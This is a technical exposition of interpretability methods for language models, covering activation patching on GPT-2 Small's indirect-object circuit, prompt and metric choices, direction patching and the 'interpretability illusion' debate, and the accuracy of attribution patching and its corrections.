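Wang and colleagues first looked for heads that affect the logits directly. Patching three heads in layers 9 and 10, which they called name movers, sharply lowered the logit difference. From the last position, these heads gave "Mary" an average of 0.59 of their attention, and their output raised the logit of whichever name they attended to. Patching two other heads, the negative name movers, raised the logit difference. These heads attend to names in the same way, but their output lowers the logit of the name they attend to.

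Wang and colleagues next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". Using path patching with the name movers' queries as the receiver, they identified four heads in layers 7 and 8. When they patched all four at once, the name movers gave more attention to the first "John" and less to "Mary". In the normal run, these "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject) evidently reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name.

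The S-inhibition heads mostly read from the second "John". Patching paths into these heads' values identified four more heads that are active there. Two attend directly to the first "John". The other two are induction heads, which attend to the word after it. Together, these four heads signal that "John" has occurred before, and where.

The full circuit has 26 heads. Its causal chain runs through attention patterns, an influence that path expansion leaves out when it holds those patterns fixed. The circuit is also much less direct than the solution in Adhikari's one-layer model, where only the unembedding follows the heads, so the effects of patching their outputs add up exactly. In GPT-2 Small, the effect of an S-inhibition head depends on how the name movers respond to its signal.

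Even so, some patches in GPT-2 Small come close to adding up. The S-inhibition heads convey both which name is repeated and where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues took these heads' outputs from prompts with one or both signals reversed and put them into the original run:

| | Position signal original | Position signal reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Name signal original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Name signal reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

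The entries are logit differences. If we treat the doubly reversed case as corrupted, the interaction term is 3.55 − 1.77 + 0.99 − 3.16 = −0.39, or about 6 per cent of the total change of 6.71. For these prompts, it is reasonable to say that position matters roughly twice as much as the name itself. The algebra did not guarantee that the interaction would be small, because the signals act through the name movers' softmax.

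The MLP layers are a counterexample. Removing any one of them except the first left the model able to do the task, but removing all the later ones together made it fail. An analyst who added up the effects of removing each layer alone would conclude that these layers hardly matter.

Backup attention heads cause the same problem. Wang and colleagues expected the model to fail when they knocked out all three name movers by replacing their outputs with averages, but the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Another round of path patching showed that other heads had taken over the name movers' role. They labelled eight of these heads backup name movers. One of the negative name movers had even started to contribute to the right answer.

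Redundancy also makes it hard to know when a circuit is complete. The 26 heads kept 87 per cent of the logit difference when every other head was set to its average. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came closer to the full model, falling short by 0.1 rather than 0.46. This closer match does not make it a better account, because leaving out heads that oppose the right answer can hide the absence of heads that support it. Wang and colleagues therefore also compared the circuit with the full model after removing the same heads from both. The two stayed close for most sets of heads, but a deliberate search found sets whose removal left them up to 3.09 logits apart.

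### Choosing the corrupted prompt

A patch traces whatever differs between the two prompts, so the result depends partly on how the prompt is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda showed this on the IOI task by patching single heads and counting a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they changed only the second occurrence of the subject, so that "Mary and John … John" became "Mary and John … Mary", they found most of the S-inhibition heads but missed at least two of the three name movers. When they replaced both names in the first clause with random ones, they found all three name movers in nearly every version of the experiment but never found the S-inhibition heads. Neither result is wrong, and Zhang and Nanda recommend trying several corruptions where the task allows it.

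Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its key words, a method Meng and colleagues popularized in 2022 while studying where GPT models store facts. This method doesn't need a second prompt with the same number of tokens, but it gives the model inputs unlike anything in its training and can change the results a great deal. When Zhang and Nanda patched windows of MLP layers in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16. The peak was two to five times lower when they instead swapped in another subject, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. For addition and subtraction in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, the swapped prompts gave the sharper peak, so noise doesn't always exaggerate peaks.

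The IOI circuit suggests what goes wrong. On clean prompts, the name movers gave 0.58 of their attention to the right name. With a swapped name, they attended just as selectively to the other one. With noise, they split their attention, giving 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' values recovered the full logit difference in the swapped prompts, but only about half of it in the noisy ones. The noise had apparently disrupted parts of the mechanism beyond the information it was meant to remove. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative but recommend swapped prompts whenever suitable pairs exist.

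### Choosing the metric

The choice of metric also affects whether the effects of patches seem to add up. Suppose only two tokens are in play, the logit difference on the corrupted prompt is −4, and restoring either of two heads adds 2. Restoring both adds 4, so the effects are additive in logits. But the probability of the right answer rises from 0.02 to 0.12 with either head restored and to 0.50 with both. Each head alone adds 0.10 and the two together add 0.48, so the softmax alone makes more than half of the combined change look like an interaction. This may account for some of the gap between windows and single layers in GPT-2 XL, which Zhang and Nanda measured in probabilities, but they typically found a gap of at least 20 per cent with logit differences too.

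Measuring a patch's effect by probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted IOI prompts, the original answer had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. Patching one of the two negative name movers lowered it by 0.022, too little to count as a detection. Using the logit difference instead, they detected both heads.

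Heimersheim and Nanda also trust the logit difference most, partly because it is nearly linear in what the components write. But it can improve even when a patch only damages the model. On a corrupted prompt, the model usually favours the wrong answer strongly, so a patch that makes its predictions more uniform lowers that answer's logit, which looks like partial recovery. Checking the two logits separately reveals this problem. Accuracy is the riskiest metric for exploration, because a head that adds the last small amount needed to cross the threshold seems to produce the whole effect, even though other heads supplied the rest.

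### Several routes to one fact

In studies of factual recall, patching a single site can mislead even when the prompts and metric are well chosen. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) examines which layers have to process the name in a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" before the model can answer "German". It uses 2,000 prompts for each of two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers).

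The first experiment froze the stream at the name's positions after a chosen layer, so every later layer received the same state there. On average, the models still gave the right answer when the freeze came after about layer 5 in LLaMA and layer 8 in Qwen. A natural interpretation is that the state at the name already holds the fact by then.

A second experiment contradicts this in many cases. Hochman and colleagues gave all later layers the same frozen state, but ran the earlier layers with states from a prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. The answer was now wrong for 44.5 per cent of prompts in LLaMA and 56 per cent in Qwen. In the first experiment, the earlier layers had still processed "Angela Merkel", and the frozen state was often sufficient only because later positions could also read from those layers.

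To find out which layers were needed, they searched for a minimal route, a set of layers that can produce the answer but can't if any layer is removed. If a route goes from layer 4 to layer 8, layer 8 receives layer 4's output at the name's positions. Because layers only add to the stream, this leaves out what layers 5 to 7 would have written there. The skipped layers hold the Bill Gates states, so other positions that read from them get information favoring the wrong answer.

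The routes averaged about 6 steps in LLaMA and 8 in Qwen, counting the embedding. A third of the routes in LLaMA and 79 per cent in Qwen skipped at least one layer. When Hochman and colleagues continued the search past the end of the first route, they found a different route to the same answer for more than 80 per cent of prompts in both models. These alternatives were longer and ended much deeper, around layer 14 in LLaMA and 18 in Qwen. For about a third of prompts, the start of one route could be joined to the end of the other.

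This combines the two patterns that single patches handle worst. The steps within a route depend on one another, like an AND, so restoring one step may have no effect. The routes are alternatives, like an OR, so disrupting one route may do little harm. A weak result for a single layer is therefore poor evidence that the layer plays no part in recalling the fact. The weak single-layer effects that Zhang and Nanda found in GPT-2 XL would be consistent with this, although that is a different and older model.

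The alternative routes are less certain than the main ones. The search was greedy, always taking the longest jump that still worked, so it probably missed some routes. Their depth also depends on what fills the skipped layers. When Hochman and colleagues used the route's own latest state instead of the Bill Gates states, the routes kept roughly the same length, but in LLaMA they ended near layer 18 instead of 14. And a jump from layer 4 to layer 8 gives layer 8 an input it would not get in normal use. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that the models may never use the deeper routes without intervention.

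## Patching a single direction: experiments and a known illusion

Replacing a head's whole output can change several signals at once, such as the name and position signals of the S-inhibition heads in the indirect object circuit. If each signal has its own direction, as the linear representation hypothesis proposes, a researcher can replace one without changing the other. Because components read the residual stream linearly, replacing the signal along one direction doesn't change what a component reads from other directions, except through normalisation.

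Let a_A and a_B be the activations at one place in the model on prompts A and B, and let v be a direction of length 1. The patch runs prompt B with

a_new = a_B + [v · (a_A − a_B)] v

The dot product measures how far the two activations differ along v, and the patch adds that much of v to a_B. With a_A = (3, 1), a_B = (1, 5) and v = (1, 0), the new activation is (3, 5), which takes its first coordinate from A and its second from B. To patch a multidimensional subspace, we add one such term for each of several perpendicular directions.

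Choosing v is difficult. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses gradient descent to adjust v until patching along it makes the model behave as if the relevant feature had its value from prompt A. DAS requires no prior knowledge of the mechanism, but the direction it finds is not necessarily where the model stores that feature.

### An effect that neither prompt produces

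Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this conclusion can be wrong. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and the rest of the model reads only the second. Prompt A gives a_A = (1, 0) and prompt B gives a_B = (−1, 0). Patching the whole activation from A into B changes it by (2, 0), which doesn't change the output because nothing reads the first coordinate.

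We now patch along v = (1, 1)/√2. The dot product of v with (2, 0) is √2, and √2 times v is (1, 1). The patched activation is therefore (0, 1), and the output changes because the second coordinate has risen from 0 to 1, even though that coordinate is 0 on both prompts.

The formula uses v twice, first to measure how the prompts differ and then to change the activation. In this example, the prompts differ along the first coordinate, but only the second affects the output. Makelov and colleagues call the first kind of direction "causally disconnected" and the second "dormant". Patching along either one alone doesn't change the output. Every step in the example is linear, so nonlinearity doesn't cause the problem.

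Many such combinations are possible among MLP neurons. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the stream. Makelov and colleagues expect an illusory direction in most MLP layers that lie between two components communicating through the stream. The neurons receive the signal between those components as part of their input, so some pattern of activity that doesn't affect the stream will usually vary with the signal. The layer can also write in almost any direction, so some other pattern could imitate the signal if it were active.

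### The experiments

Makelov and colleagues tested this on the names task in GPT-2 Small. They paired prompts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with versions that had the first two names swapped. They then trained one direction in the neurons of MLP layer 8 and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last position. The S-inhibition heads have written the position signal to the stream by then, but this MLP layer has no significant role in the original circuit.

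They measured how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. A reduction of 100 per cent makes the difference zero, and a larger one gives the wrong name the higher logit on average. They also counted how often the patch switched the model's prediction to the wrong name.

| Patch | Fall in logit difference | Predictions switched |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons of MLP layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
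| Trained direction in those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Read part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Read part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The "read part" of a direction is what remains after removing the part that later components ignore. For the MLP, the removed part is whatever its output matrix maps to zero. In the residual stream, later components together read every direction, so Makelov and colleagues kept only the part of the direction that lies in the 192 dimensions read by the three name movers' queries.

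Removing the unread part of each direction eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect but little of the stream direction's. The two parts of the MLP direction had lengths of 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture in the example. Overfitting to particular names or sentences does not explain the result, because the test prompts used new names and templates. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, training found a direction with an even stronger effect. A random layer can't have learned to represent the position of a name, so this is strong evidence that the method can find an effective direction in a layer that hasn't learned to represent it.

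They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. For each pair of prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", they trained a direction in an MLP layer to make the model answer "Rome" instead of "Paris". These patches often worked, but the effect vanished when they patched only the read part of the direction, and patching the whole layer did almost nothing.

The result also bears on rank-one model editing (ROME), which changes a fact by adding a rank-one matrix to one MLP layer's output matrix. In layers 20 to 35, a related one-direction intervention closely approximated ROME's edits, and it stopped working once Makelov and colleagues removed the unread part. This would explain why Hase and colleagues had earlier found that such edits can succeed in layers that don't appear to store the fact.

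Makelov and colleagues propose repeating a successful patch with the read part alone and comparing how much the read and unread parts vary between prompts. If the effect disappears and the read part hardly varies, the patch has probably activated a dormant path. They also recommend training directions in the residual stream rather than inside MLP layers and checking them with evidence beyond the model's final output.

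### Is "illusion" the right word?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that activations naturally vary in directions that later components ignore, so a faithful representation can lie partly in those directions. In their view, a case like the MLP direction would be "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

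Wu and colleagues' main counterexample is a small network that Makelov and colleagues had used as an illustration. It turns an input x into three neurons, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is x. The third neuron carries the signal, so (0, 0, 1) should count as a good direction. Patching along it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. But its read part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). When Wu and colleagues patched with that vector, the output reached only 1.8, so the check would reject a good direction.

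But that vector is shorter than 1, and the patch formula requires a unit vector. If we rescale it, the output reaches 5 and the good direction passes. (Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, which is true of a term in their formula but not of the patch itself.) Even so, the check can't distinguish the good direction from the illusory one in this network. The output reads only one direction, so after rescaling, the part it reads is the same for every candidate, and the illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 passes too. The counterexample is weaker evidence against the check in GPT-2 Small, where an MLP layer writes to 768 dimensions.

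Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiments. GPT-2 Small gets 91.6 per cent of the names prompts right, so they regard a patch that switches 4.2 per cent of predictions as a failure to find anything. The logit measure can also overstate a patch's effect, since lowering the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 cuts the logit difference by about 50 per cent. But the average logit difference was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1, so that example is far from typical. A fall of 46.7 per cent would cut those odds to between 6 and 7 to 1. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that circuits often spread a signal over several components, so one component need not switch the prediction alone.

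The criticism of the factual experiments is harder to answer. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it might have learned only to produce the other fact's answer. Wu and colleagues would want each direction trained on many examples and tested on separate facts.

The two groups largely agree on the measurements for the names task. When Wu and colleagues repeated the training, patches in the stream switched about 70 per cent of predictions, and patches in the MLP switched 4 per cent. The two groups disagree about what such an effect means. In the two-coordinate example, patching along (1, −1)/√2 lowers the output by 1, which exactly cancels the effect of patching along (1, 1)/√2. We could therefore say that the activation contains two working signals that normally cancel, or that it contains no working signal.

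Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity, and they note that rotating the neurons in their small network would swap the "illusory" and "faithful" directions. They still prefer the second description for real models, because near-perfect cancellation in so many MLP layers seems unlikely and because the effect appears even with random weights. The evidence favours their narrower claim that MLP layer 8 does not normally supply the position signal. Patching along the trained direction does show how later layers would respond to such a signal, which is close to what Wu and colleagues find interesting.

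### When a part has more effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, treat the illusion as an extreme case of a more general pattern. Let Δ be the difference a_A − a_B and let w be the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. To first order,

effect of patching along v = (w · v)(v · Δ)

effect of patching the whole activation = w · Δ

If we split the activation into directions at right angles, their separate effects add up to w · Δ. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others together push the output back. For a single pair of prompts, the largest effect any direction can have is

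½ (w · Δ + |w| |Δ|)

and the direction that achieves it lies halfway between w and Δ. In the two-coordinate example, w is (0, 1) and Δ is (2, 0), so the maximum is ½ (0 + 2) = 1. The illusory direction was the strongest one available.

DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the target answer becomes more probable, so DAS tends to favour such directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, SmolLM2, Qwen2.5, Llama and Gemma-2 families, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Their 90 tasks covered grammar, sentiment, facts and the two-names problem.

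They first patched the final stream at the last position, where exchanging the whole state has the same effect on the output as switching prompts. Patching with DAS had a significantly larger effect than switching prompts in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and the typical effect was 1.6 to 3 times as large, depending on the model. When they changed only the loss, so that DAS was trained to match the effect of switching prompts, its effect was typically within 3 per cent of that target, so the excess evidently came from the original training objective.

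Inside the network, they compared DAS with whole-state patching at 18,221 sites in the six smallest models, where a site is one region of the sentence at one layer. DAS had the larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output even though patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with one other region of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, and the median was 4 per cent of the effect of switching prompts.

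Much of the excess depends on attention. A change at one position can alter how strongly later positions attend to it, and the formula for the largest effect applies here too, with w as the gradient of an attention score. Even if a head reads none of the difference between the prompts, a patch along the right direction can raise its attention score, and softmax can then turn a small attention weight into a large one.

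To measure this, Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the patches with all later attention patterns frozen at their values from the unpatched run. One prompt given to Qwen2.5-0.5B was a film review containing "I cherished it". At "cherished" in layer 10, patching the whole state produced about a tenth of the effect of switching prompts, while patching the DAS direction produced 86 per cent. With attention frozen, the DAS figure fell to 9 per cent.

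Across all sites in the six models, freezing attention removed 58 per cent of DAS's excess, while whole-state patching kept 0.90 of its summed effect. This suggests that most of the effect of whole-state patches on these tasks doesn't depend on changes in attention patterns, which path expansion treats as fixed. But the 0.90 is based on a total over many sites, and changes in attention can matter far more at some of them, as they do where the S-inhibition heads redirect the name movers. The outputs of the MLP layers and normalisation could also still change, so the figure doesn't show that the rest of the computation is linear.

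The first-order theory is less reliable inside the network than at the end. At 4,894 sites, DAS exceeded even the predicted maximum, mostly through attention. Inside the network, Tanyel and Ayvaz studied only single directions and tested models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on only three grammar tasks. None of the models had instruction tuning. Their whole-state patches covered only the last token of a region, alone or with one other region, so they could miss information that acts through several places together.

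### Evidence that a model uses a direction

A successful direction patch shows that later parts of the model respond to a particular change, but not that the model makes that change itself when the prompt changes. To establish that, we also need to know what writes to the direction, what reads from it, and whether patching the whole activation has a similar effect.

Makelov and colleagues gathered this evidence for their direction in the residual stream, finding that the S-inhibition heads write to it. They also used a gradient, with no training on the final answer, to compute the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other. This direction had a cosine of 0.78 with the trained direction, against about 0.03 for random directions, and patching along it reduced the logit difference by 111.5 per cent. Using one gradient for many prompts assumes that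 normalisation is nearly linear across them. They justify this by noting that the normalisation scale varies little between examples.

Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that even this direction had a larger effect than the whole stream, 140.7 per cent against 123.6. A direction that the model really uses can therefore produce an excess, but the size of the patch's effect then overstates how much the model's own signal contributes. They recommend reporting the whole-state effect beside that of every learned direction and attributing any excess to the training objective. Where the whole state has no effect, they advise against taking the direction's effect as evidence that the model uses that site. The site may still play a part if backup components or alternative routes mask its effect.

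## Attribution patching: tests of a gradient estimate against real patches

Activation patching requires a separate run of the model for each patch, so testing every neuron this way is impractical. Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*). Attribution patching estimates the effects of all these patches at once, assuming that the metric responds linearly to each change.

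### The estimate and its cost

Let M(a) be the metric, such as the logit difference, as a function of one patched activation a. If the patch changes a to a + δ, its real effect is M(a + δ) − M(a). A Taylor expansion splits this effect into terms:

M(a + δ) − M(a) = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Here g is the gradient of M at a, and H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as a moves. Attribution patching keeps only the first term:

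estimate = g · δ

If a patch changes two entries of a head's output by 2 and −1, and the gradient is (0.3, 0.1), the estimate is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

The method is fast because a single backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the gradient for every activation in the model. Two forward passes supply the activations on the two prompts, and each estimate then takes only a multiplication and a sum. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda calculates the saving for GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads. Patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. A backward pass uses about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching uses about as much as four, which is 30,000 times less. Nanda concedes that the comparison is a little unfair, because a researcher could patch whole layers first and divide up only the important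 ones.

The gradient comes from the run that receives the patch, which is the corrupted run for denoising and the clean run for noising. This gradient is zero if the metric is at a minimum in that run. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, point out that this rules out one popular metric, the KL divergence between the patched and unpatched predictions. That divergence can't be negative and is zero before any patch, so it starts at its minimum and every estimate would be zero.

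### Small components and whole streams

Nanda expected the estimate to work for small changes and tested it on the names task in GPT-2 Small. The estimates were close to the real effects for heads' outputs, queries, keys, values and attention patterns, and for the outputs of whole attention layers and most MLP layers. They were poor for the first MLP layer and for the whole residual stream at a position.

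One reason is that the stream carries many features at once. In the earlier example M = ab, where a and b each go from 0 to 1, the estimate is exact for each input alone, because M is linear in a when b stays fixed. But if a and b are the stream's values along two directions, a single patch changes both. The real effect is then 1, while the estimate is 0 because the gradient at (0, 0) is zero. A head's output is less likely than the whole stream to contain both parts of such a combination.

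Normalisation also causes errors in the estimate. Nanda had expected the estimate to be almost perfect for stream patches near the last layer, since little except the unembedding follows them, but normalisation follows them too, and its gradient is zero along the stream's own direction. In the earlier example, the stream was (3, 4) and the gradient of the logit was (0.128, −0.096). Changing the first component's output from (3, 0) to (2.7, 0) lowers the logit by 0.0405, and the estimate is 0.0384, an error of 5 per cent. Changing it to (−3, 0) lowers the logit by 1.2, but the estimate is only 0.768, an error of 36 per cent.

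Nanda suggests freezing the normalisation scales when computing the gradient, which is reasonable if the model doesn't use them for computation. But normalisation is probably not the main source of error, since Baroni and colleagues found that removing LayerNorm from a model did not make the estimate more accurate.

Later measurements agree with Nanda's on which patches are small enough for the gradient estimate to be accurate. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports a median error in GPT-2 Small of 5.1 per cent for attention heads and 42.1 per cent for the whole residual stream.

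Nanda recommends using attribution patching to find candidate components, which a researcher then tests with real patches. An overestimate leads to one unnecessary run, but the researcher may never test a component that has a large effect and a tiny estimate.

### A saturated attention weight

Attention can produce exactly this kind of underestimate. If only one attention score varies, softmax reduces to the sigmoid function:

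attention weight = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

where s is the score relative to the other positions. Suppose a patch lowers s from 5 to −5. The head attended almost entirely to this position before the patch and hardly attends to it afterwards. The weight falls from 0.993 to 0.007, a drop of 0.987.

The sigmoid's slope at s = 5 is only 0.0066. Multiplying this by the change of −10 gives a predicted drop of 0.066, about a fifteenth of the real one. The weight is "saturated", meaning that small changes in the score barely affect it.

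The second-order term, ½ δᵀHδ, raises the predicted drop by 0.328 to 0.39, still less than half the real drop. The third-order term raises it to 1.46, more than the whole weight. Further terms don't help, because the Taylor series at s = 5 converges only for changes smaller than about 5.9.

### Poor estimates and good circuits

Syed and colleagues applied the method to edges, the connections between pairs of components, and called this edge attribution patching. For each edge, they multiplied the change in the earlier component's output by the gradient at the later component's input. Because the residual stream is additive, the later component's input is a sum, and the same gradient can be used for every earlier component that contributes to it. They then ranked the edges by the size of the estimate and kept the top ones as the circuit.

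"Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery" compares edge attribution patching with ACDC, an algorithm that finds circuits by making real patches and removing the edges that matter least. It tests both on three tasks whose circuits researchers had already worked out by hand: choosing which of two names completes a sentence, completing the documentation of a Python function, and choosing a year later than a given one. Edge attribution patching recovered the known edges best on two of the tasks, and a version of ACDC did best on the third.

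Yet the estimates themselves were poor. On the Python task, they explained only 27 per cent of the variance in the real effects. Syed and colleagues conclude from the fitted line's slope of 0.531 that the method overestimates an edge's importance by about a factor of two. For the edges with the largest errors, they moved each activation gradually to its corrupted value. The metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the gradient at the start overstated the full effect. The model for this task has four attention layers and no MLPs, so the error comes from attention and normalisation.

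Both results can be true because choosing a circuit only requires separating important edges from unimportant ones. Suppose three edges have real effects of 1, 0.4 and 0.01, and estimates of 0.5, 2 and 0.02. Every estimate is wrong by at least a factor of two, and the estimates put the top two edges in the wrong order. But any threshold between 0.02 and 0.5 keeps the two important edges and drops the third. On the names task, only six edges outside the known circuit had estimates with an absolute value above 0.25.

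R² compares the estimates with real patches, while the recovery test compares the chosen edges with a circuit that people drew, which Syed and colleagues acknowledge may be imperfect. Good recovery is therefore evidence that large estimates tend to fall on relevant edges, but not that the sizes of those estimates are right. On the Python task, running ACDC on the edges kept by attribution patching gave better results than attribution patching alone.

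### Two repairs for missed components

Kramár and colleagues found two common reasons why attribution patching misses components, saturation and cancellation. Their improved method, AtP\*, includes a fix for each.

To correct for saturation, the method recomputes the attention weights exactly after changing a query or key, and uses the gradient only from the weights onwards. In the sigmoid example, this replaces the predicted drop of 0.066 with the true drop of 0.987, which is then multiplied by the gradient of the metric with respect to the weight. Doing this for every query and key takes less compute than two forward passes. On one test prompt in Pythia-12B, many of the missed components were queries and keys whose patches greatly changed the attention weights, and this correction accounted for most of the improvement.

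Cancellation happens when a component's direct effect and its effect through later components nearly offset each other, as in partial erasure. Suppose a head raises the logit difference by 2 directly and lowers it by 1.8 through a later layer, so its total effect is 0.2. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is −2, an error of 11 per cent, the estimated total effect is zero.

The repair, called GradDrop, runs one backward pass per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output. Blocking the layer that opposes the head gives an estimate of 2, and blocking any of the other 11 layers gives 0. The method adds the absolute values and divides by 11, one less than the number of layers, because blocking the head's own layer always removes its direct effect. The result is 2/11, or about 0.18, so the head no longer looks irrelevant, though the closeness to the true value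 of 0.2 is a coincidence.

Kramár and colleagues checked this explanation on three neurons that GradDrop had most clearly recovered. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, which suggests heavy cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so something else must explain why the plain estimate missed it.

"AtP\*: An efficient and scalable method for localizing LLM behaviour to components" reports that plain attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than every alternative tested, and that AtP\* did better still. To check for effects the estimates missed, the paper proposes making real patches to random groups of components with low estimates and using the results to bound how large a missed effect could be.

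### Adding the second-order term

Zhang and Wang estimate the leading part of the error directly, by adding the term that attribution patching leaves out:

corrected estimate = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The full Hessian would be enormous, but the formula uses only the product Hδ. A program can get this product by computing the gradient, taking its dot product with δ, and differentiating the result. In the reported timings, the correction took nearly three times as long as plain attribution patching.

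A single second-order step can be inaccurate for a large patch, so they also divide the patch into equal steps and recompute the gradient and the second-order term at the start of each. In the sigmoid example, five steps give a predicted drop of 0.994, close to the real 0.987. Most of this improvement comes from measuring the slope at five points, since the five gradients alone give 0.980.

The main test compared the estimates with real patches for the five components with the largest real effects. The figures below are average errors as a percentage of the range of real effects. The last column is for integrated gradients, which here averages the gradient at ten points along the path of the patch.

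| Model and task | Gradient only | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | not run |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | not run |

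For Pythia-410M, the one-step correction more than doubled the error. Zhang and Wang attribute this to patches too large for a single expansion, and the sigmoid shows how that can happen. If s falls from 2 to −8, the weight falls by 0.88. The gradient predicts a fall of 1.05, which is fairly close, but adding the second-order term raises the prediction to 5.05.

The large errors on the factual prompts are harder to explain as curvature. For a smooth model, integrated gradients approaches the exact effect of a patch as the number of steps grows. In Gemma-2-2B, integrated gradients and the five-step correction have almost the same error, about 41 per cent. On the Pythia names task, increasing the number of steps from 10 to 35 raised the error of integrated gradients slightly, to 18.47 per cent. This suggests that the calculations had already converged and that the remaining error has another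 source, such as a mismatch between the patch that the gradient methods approximate and the one made in the experiment. The fall from 53.19 to 48.69 per cent in Llama may therefore understate how well the correction handles curvature.

An error in the gradient estimate can move an important head far down the ranking. Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small had an effect of 0.765 on the names task when measured with real patches, which ranked it 7th among the model's 144 heads. The gradient estimate was 0.174, which ranked it 27th, so an analyst who kept only the top 20 would have missed it. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

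The correction had a much smaller effect on the ranking as a whole. The correlation between the estimated and real rankings of all 144 heads was 0.568 before it and 0.567 after. But the share of the real top 20 heads that appeared in the estimated top 20 rose from 95 to 100 per cent. On the task of choosing a later year, the five-step correction raised the overlap between the estimated and real top five heads from 70.1 to 83.2 per cent.

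### A score for unreliable estimates

Zhang and Wang also use the second-order term as a warning. Their reliability score divides it by the first-order estimate:

score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |g · δ|

A high score means the estimate is unreliable. Head 11 in layer 4 scored 1.32, and the first sigmoid example scores 4.9. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89 per cent of the components whose estimates were wrong by more than half. But it flagged 40 per cent of all components, and only about a third of those had errors that large.

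The score can also miss a large error. If s rises from 0 to 10, the weight rises by 0.5, but the gradient predicts a rise of 2.5. The score is zero because the sigmoid's second derivative is zero at s = 0, and a zero score would normally indicate a reliable estimate. Zhang and Wang's formal error bound allows for this case because it includes the remainder, which the score omits.

They recommend computing the score for every component and correcting only those above a threshold. On the names task in GPT-2, this gave 97 per cent of the benefit of correcting everything with 28 per cent of the computation. However, the score and the one-step correction require the same product Hδ, so computing the score exactly already involves most of the computation needed to correct the estimate. The score seems more useful for deciding which components need the five-step correction or a real patch.

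### Does the error arise at the component or after it?

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from the network's response after the patched component, and that earlier repairs such as AtP\* are therefore incomplete. Their evidence comes from neurons with input z and output f(z). They compared f″(z), the curvature of the activation function alone, with the second derivative of the metric with respect to z. The metric's second derivative was 2 to 66 times as large, and its correlation with f″(z) was only 0.04. Correcting the estimate by ½ f″(z)δ² produced errors above 750 per cent.

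But this comparison leaves out a factor. By the chain rule,

d²M/dz² = (dM/dh) f″(z) + (d²M/dh²) f′(z)²

The first term is the curvature of the activation function, scaled by how strongly the neuron's output affects the metric. The second is the curvature of everything after the neuron. Even if all the curvature came from the neuron itself, f″(z) alone could be a poor predictor because it omits the factor dM/dh.

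Another of Zhang and Wang's results suggests that most of the error for neurons comes from the neuron's own activation function. Replacing a neuron's input with its value from another run has the same effect as applying the activation function to that value and replacing the neuron's output with the result. The two estimates differ only in whether the gradient passes through the activation function. In Pythia-2.8B, the median error was 35.4 per cent for neuron inputs and 6.2 per cent for neuron outputs. The Hessian correction reduced the error for inputs only to 15.6 per cent. Recomputing the activation function exactly and using the gradient after it, much as AtP\* does with attention weights, therefore leaves less error than the correction does and needs no second derivatives.

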